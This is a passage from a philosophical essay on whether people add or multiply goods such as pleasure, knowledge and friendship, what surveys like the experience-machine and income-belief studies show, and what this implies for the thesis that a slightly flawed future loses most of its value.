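*Is Money Overrated* (Perez-Truglia and Rubião, 2026) shows what happens when people learn that they were wrong about something in their own lives. The study asked 2,775 people in the United States how much a 20% rise in income would add to life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they expected it to add 6.8 points for themselves and 5.2 for the average person. A randomly chosen group then read about research that found an effect of about 1 point, partly because people get used to having more and start to want more.

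Afterwards, those who had read about the research expected 4.2 points for themselves and 2.5 for the average person, compared with 7.0 and 5.8 in the control group. So they moved about 70% of the way to the research figure for others, but less than half of the way for themselves. They may have had some reason to treat themselves differently, since an average effect needn't apply to everyone. A month later, about a third of the change in their beliefs remained.

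Participants who had read about the research were also less willing to take a job with 20% more pay and 20% longer hours, but only by 0.09 standard deviations. Perez-Truglia and Rubião estimate that each one-point drop in the satisfaction people expect from income lowers their willingness to take such a job by 0.033 standard deviations. If this holds at every level of expectation, lowering people's expectations to the research figure would reduce their willingness by only about 0.2 standard deviations. People may want income for reasons other than satisfaction, and the study's model allows for this.

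Income is mostly a cause of a good life rather than part of one. The participants learned what money does without having to change their minds about what makes a life good. The study is therefore a reason to distrust the weights people give to goods that matter mainly for their effects. Those weights could be wrong by a factor of five. The study gives no reason to think more information would change how much people value friendship for its own sake.

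Information would correct some of the other errors in the earlier experiments. It could convince people that the experience machine won't break down, or that the larger set of dinnerware contains every intact piece in the smaller one. A reminder about the long-term future changed many people's judgements about human extinction. Forethought's essay calls an error transparent if the person who made it recognises it once somebody points it out, and most of these errors are probably transparent in this sense.

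Other disagreements would remain however much people learned. Two people can understand the story of the machine and believe it, yet one enters and the other refuses however pleasant the machine becomes, without either making a factual mistake. The experiment with the lecture on happiness suggests that learning about a good can change how much people want it without changing how they think it depends on other things.

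Inconsistent answers are harder to classify. A person who would stay out of the machine if they were outside, and stay in if they were inside, can see that the value of the two lives doesn't explain both choices. But they can't tell from this which choice to change. They might decide that they had undervalued contact with reality, or that they had been clinging to the familiar.

Researchers could study this process by showing people the conflicts among their own answers, giving them good arguments on each side and letting them revise. They would need to ask again some months later, since most of the change in beliefs about income faded within a month. Comparing people who at first add goods with people who at first multiply them would be especially informative. If both groups moved towards the same view, idealized values would look more determinate than Carlsmith fears, though at least one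 group's first answers would have poorly predicted its later ones.

### Where reflection might lead

Forethought's essay gives some reason to hope for agreement, since much apparent moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, only because they expect it to have different effects on society. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think much of today's moral agreement is also shallow. People with very different ideas of a good life all want health because it helps with almost everything. Some moral agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

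Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place, which optimists about convergence would deny. On a subjectivist view, though, it is hard to see what would draw them together.

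They also list "free parameters" that reflection would have to settle, including how to trade goods off against one another and the mathematical form of any diminishing returns. The elasticity of substitution is a parameter of this kind. Whether losing one good leaves almost no value can depend on whether the elasticity is close to 1 or closer to 2. Two people could therefore reflect equally well, agree about which goods matter, and still disagree about whether value is fragile.

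In Forethought's essay on near-best futures, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that reflection is unlikely to make people's moral views more "easygoing", meaning more willing to count a wide range of futures as close to the best. They reach this conclusion by going through the main kinds of view:

- **Value grows in proportion to resources.** An ideal society that fills the Milky Way then has only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Civilization would also have to put most of those resources to almost exactly the best use.
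- **Value has a low upper limit, and goods and bads count separately.** Suppose one star's worth of flourishing gets halfway to the limit for goods, and one star's worth of misery gets halfway to the limit for bads. A civilization that flourishes around 10²² stars then loses about half of its achievable value if life around just one of them is miserable.
- **Value has a low upper limit, and bads are subtracted from goods first.** This view is easygoing, but it has strange implications. If millions of galaxies of goods exactly balance the bads, adding a paradise around one more star turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

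This is a good reason not to expect reflection to make people easier to please, but little reason to expect it to make them treat goods as complements. If value is proportional to resources, pleasure could be the only good, and if the limits are separate, the damage comes from an evil that is present, not from a good that is missing. The argument is also about which views are plausible, not which ones people would end up with. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it intuitive that a common-sense utopia would be nearly as good as possible, and people who reflect might decide to keep that intuition and accept the strange implications.

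### From one life to a whole future

Evidence that people multiply goods within a life would apply to whole futures more easily than evidence that people add them. If a life without friendship is worth nothing, a future in which nobody has friends contains only worthless lives. Such a future can have value only if something outside anyone's life matters, such as unseen beauty. But if friendless lives are worth a good deal, a future could still lose nearly all its value for reasons that don't show up in any single life. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's world of happy and free clones, for example, each clone may have a good life, but the clones lack diversity.

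It also matters whether a good is missing everywhere or just unevenly shared. In a world of two people, one might have all the pleasure and the other all the knowledge. If the value of each life is its pleasure times its knowledge, both lives are worthless and so is the world. If the value of the world is its total pleasure times its total knowledge, this world is as good as one where the two people share both equally. Most of the experiments described a single life, so they can't show which of these rules people would apply to a world.

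People's limited desire for goods in their own lives may not carry over to a whole future either. Even if Hornsey's respondents are right that more happiness eventually adds nothing to one life, a world can use its extra resources to give someone else a happy life. Forethought's essay similarly argues that people's self-interested wants are usually satisfied sooner than their altruistic ones. Abundance might therefore compensate for a missing good across a whole future even if it couldn't within one life.

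### Beyond the range of the data

Nearly everyone in the surveys has a moderate amount of every good, while the thesis is about futures with astronomical amounts of some goods and none of another. Forethought's essay notes that theories of wellbeing can agree on familiar cases and disagree everywhere else, just as many curves can pass through the same few points and then diverge.

Life might be worthless below some minimum of friendship, for example, much as people may need some minimum amount of nature. A larger survey sample could reveal such a minimum only if it included people who have almost no friends.

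Very high levels of goods cause a different problem, because even researchers who knew the exact rule for combining goods would have to say which future they were comparing the flawed one with. Suppose a life's value is √x + √y, and a typical life today has one unit of pleasure (x) and one of knowledge (y). Losing all knowledge then halves the life's value. If pleasure rises to a million units, the life is worth 1,001 with today's level of knowledge and 1,000 with none, so losing knowledge lowers its value by only 0.1%. But a life with a million units of both would be worth 2,000, twice as much as the life without knowledge.

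Thought experiments can describe such extremes, but people's moral intuitions developed in ordinary life. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, points out that all the main moral systems agree that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good. He compares them to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for several stops and then end in towns on opposite sides of the map. A survey about cases where the systems agree can't show which one a person follows.

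### Small differences under extreme optimization

Carlsmith considers a version of the fragility thesis about differences between sets of values. Suppose two people with different values agree on familiar cases. If a very powerful mind searches every possible arrangement of the universe for the best one by the first person's values, it may find something so unfamiliar that the two no longer agree. The second person might like the result no better than an arrangement picked at random.

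People usually apply this argument to artificial minds, but Carlsmith sees nothing in it that exempts humans. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with experience machines, which by Yudkowsky's standards would destroy all value. Even people who care only about happiness might disagree slightly about what the best possible pleasure is. Carlsmith calls the idea that people's values would reliably converge if they reflected a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He doesn't conclude that people's values are worthless by one another's standards, and he thinks many humans would create a far better future than a machine that cares only about paperclips.

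Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways of being slightly different from us. Removing boredom completely is a bigger change than caring 5% less about it. Suppose two people rate every possible future from 0 to 1, and their ratings never differ by more than 0.01. Then the second person rates the first person's favourite future at most 0.02 below their own favourite. A small difference in values can therefore lead to disaster only if it is small in familiar cases, or in how one would describe the values, but large somewhere else.

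How goods combine affects which changes are dangerous. Suppose someone gives pleasure a weight of 0.45 and knowledge a weight of 0.55, and a mind with slightly different values divides a fixed stock of resources between the two goods. The table shows how much of the achievable value this person gets:

| How the goods combine | The mind swaps the two weights | The mind gives knowledge no weight |
|---|---|---|
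| Weighted sum | 82% | 82% |
| Product, with the weights as powers | 98% | 0% |

If the goods add up, the mind puts everything into whichever good it favours, so a small error in the weights loses as much value as leaving knowledge out altogether. If the goods multiply, leaving knowledge out is ruinous, but swapping the weights does almost no harm because the mind still provides plenty of both goods. Evidence that people see goods as complements should therefore make us worry more about omissions and less about errors of emphasis. The damage from either mistake also depends on how hard the mind pursues its aims and whether anyone can correct it later, which no study of people's judgements about goods can establish.

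### Which findings should shift confidence

A finding should change our confidence in the thesis only if its probability depends on whether the thesis is true. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a life in the experience machine is worth almost nothing by people's idealized values. They think the chance that about half of participants would choose the machine for Boris was 20% if this claim is true and 60% if it is false. The result should lower their confidence to 25%.

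Now suppose they also think there is a 50% chance that reflection would change people so much that present judgements are no guide, in which case the result had a 40% chance whether or not the claim is true. Their confidence should then fall only to about 38%, so doubts about idealization weaken the evidence but don't make it worthless.

| Finding | What it should do to confidence in the thesis |
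|---|---|
| About half chose the machine for Boris when life in it was far more enjoyable | Lower it for contact with reality |
| More than 90% chose reality for Boris when both lives were equally pleasant | Raise confidence that value has more than one dimension, which the thesis requires, but say nothing about the size of the loss |
| Kriegel would be indifferent between a life without feeling and no life | Raise it slightly for consciousness, but not for other goods |
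| Satisfaction with health adds slightly more for students who are satisfied with their knowledge and leisure | Little, because causes or the rating scale could produce the pattern |
| People prefer gambles that pair good health with a long life | Little, because a sum over the years predicts the same |
| People prefer one good for certain to a coin toss between both and neither | Little, because cautious people would do so however goods combine |
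| People overestimate how much income adds to satisfaction | Nothing directly, but it weakens evidence that relies on people's beliefs about causes |

The Boris result deserves more weight than a typical refusal to enter the machine, because Weijers removed several distractions that people would probably want to ignore on reflection. But his participants all came from one country, and people in cultures that put less emphasis on maximizing life satisfaction might be less willing to trade reality for pleasure. If such differences shrank when people from different cultures heard the same facts and arguments, it would be easier to believe that the thesis refers to a single set of idealized human values.
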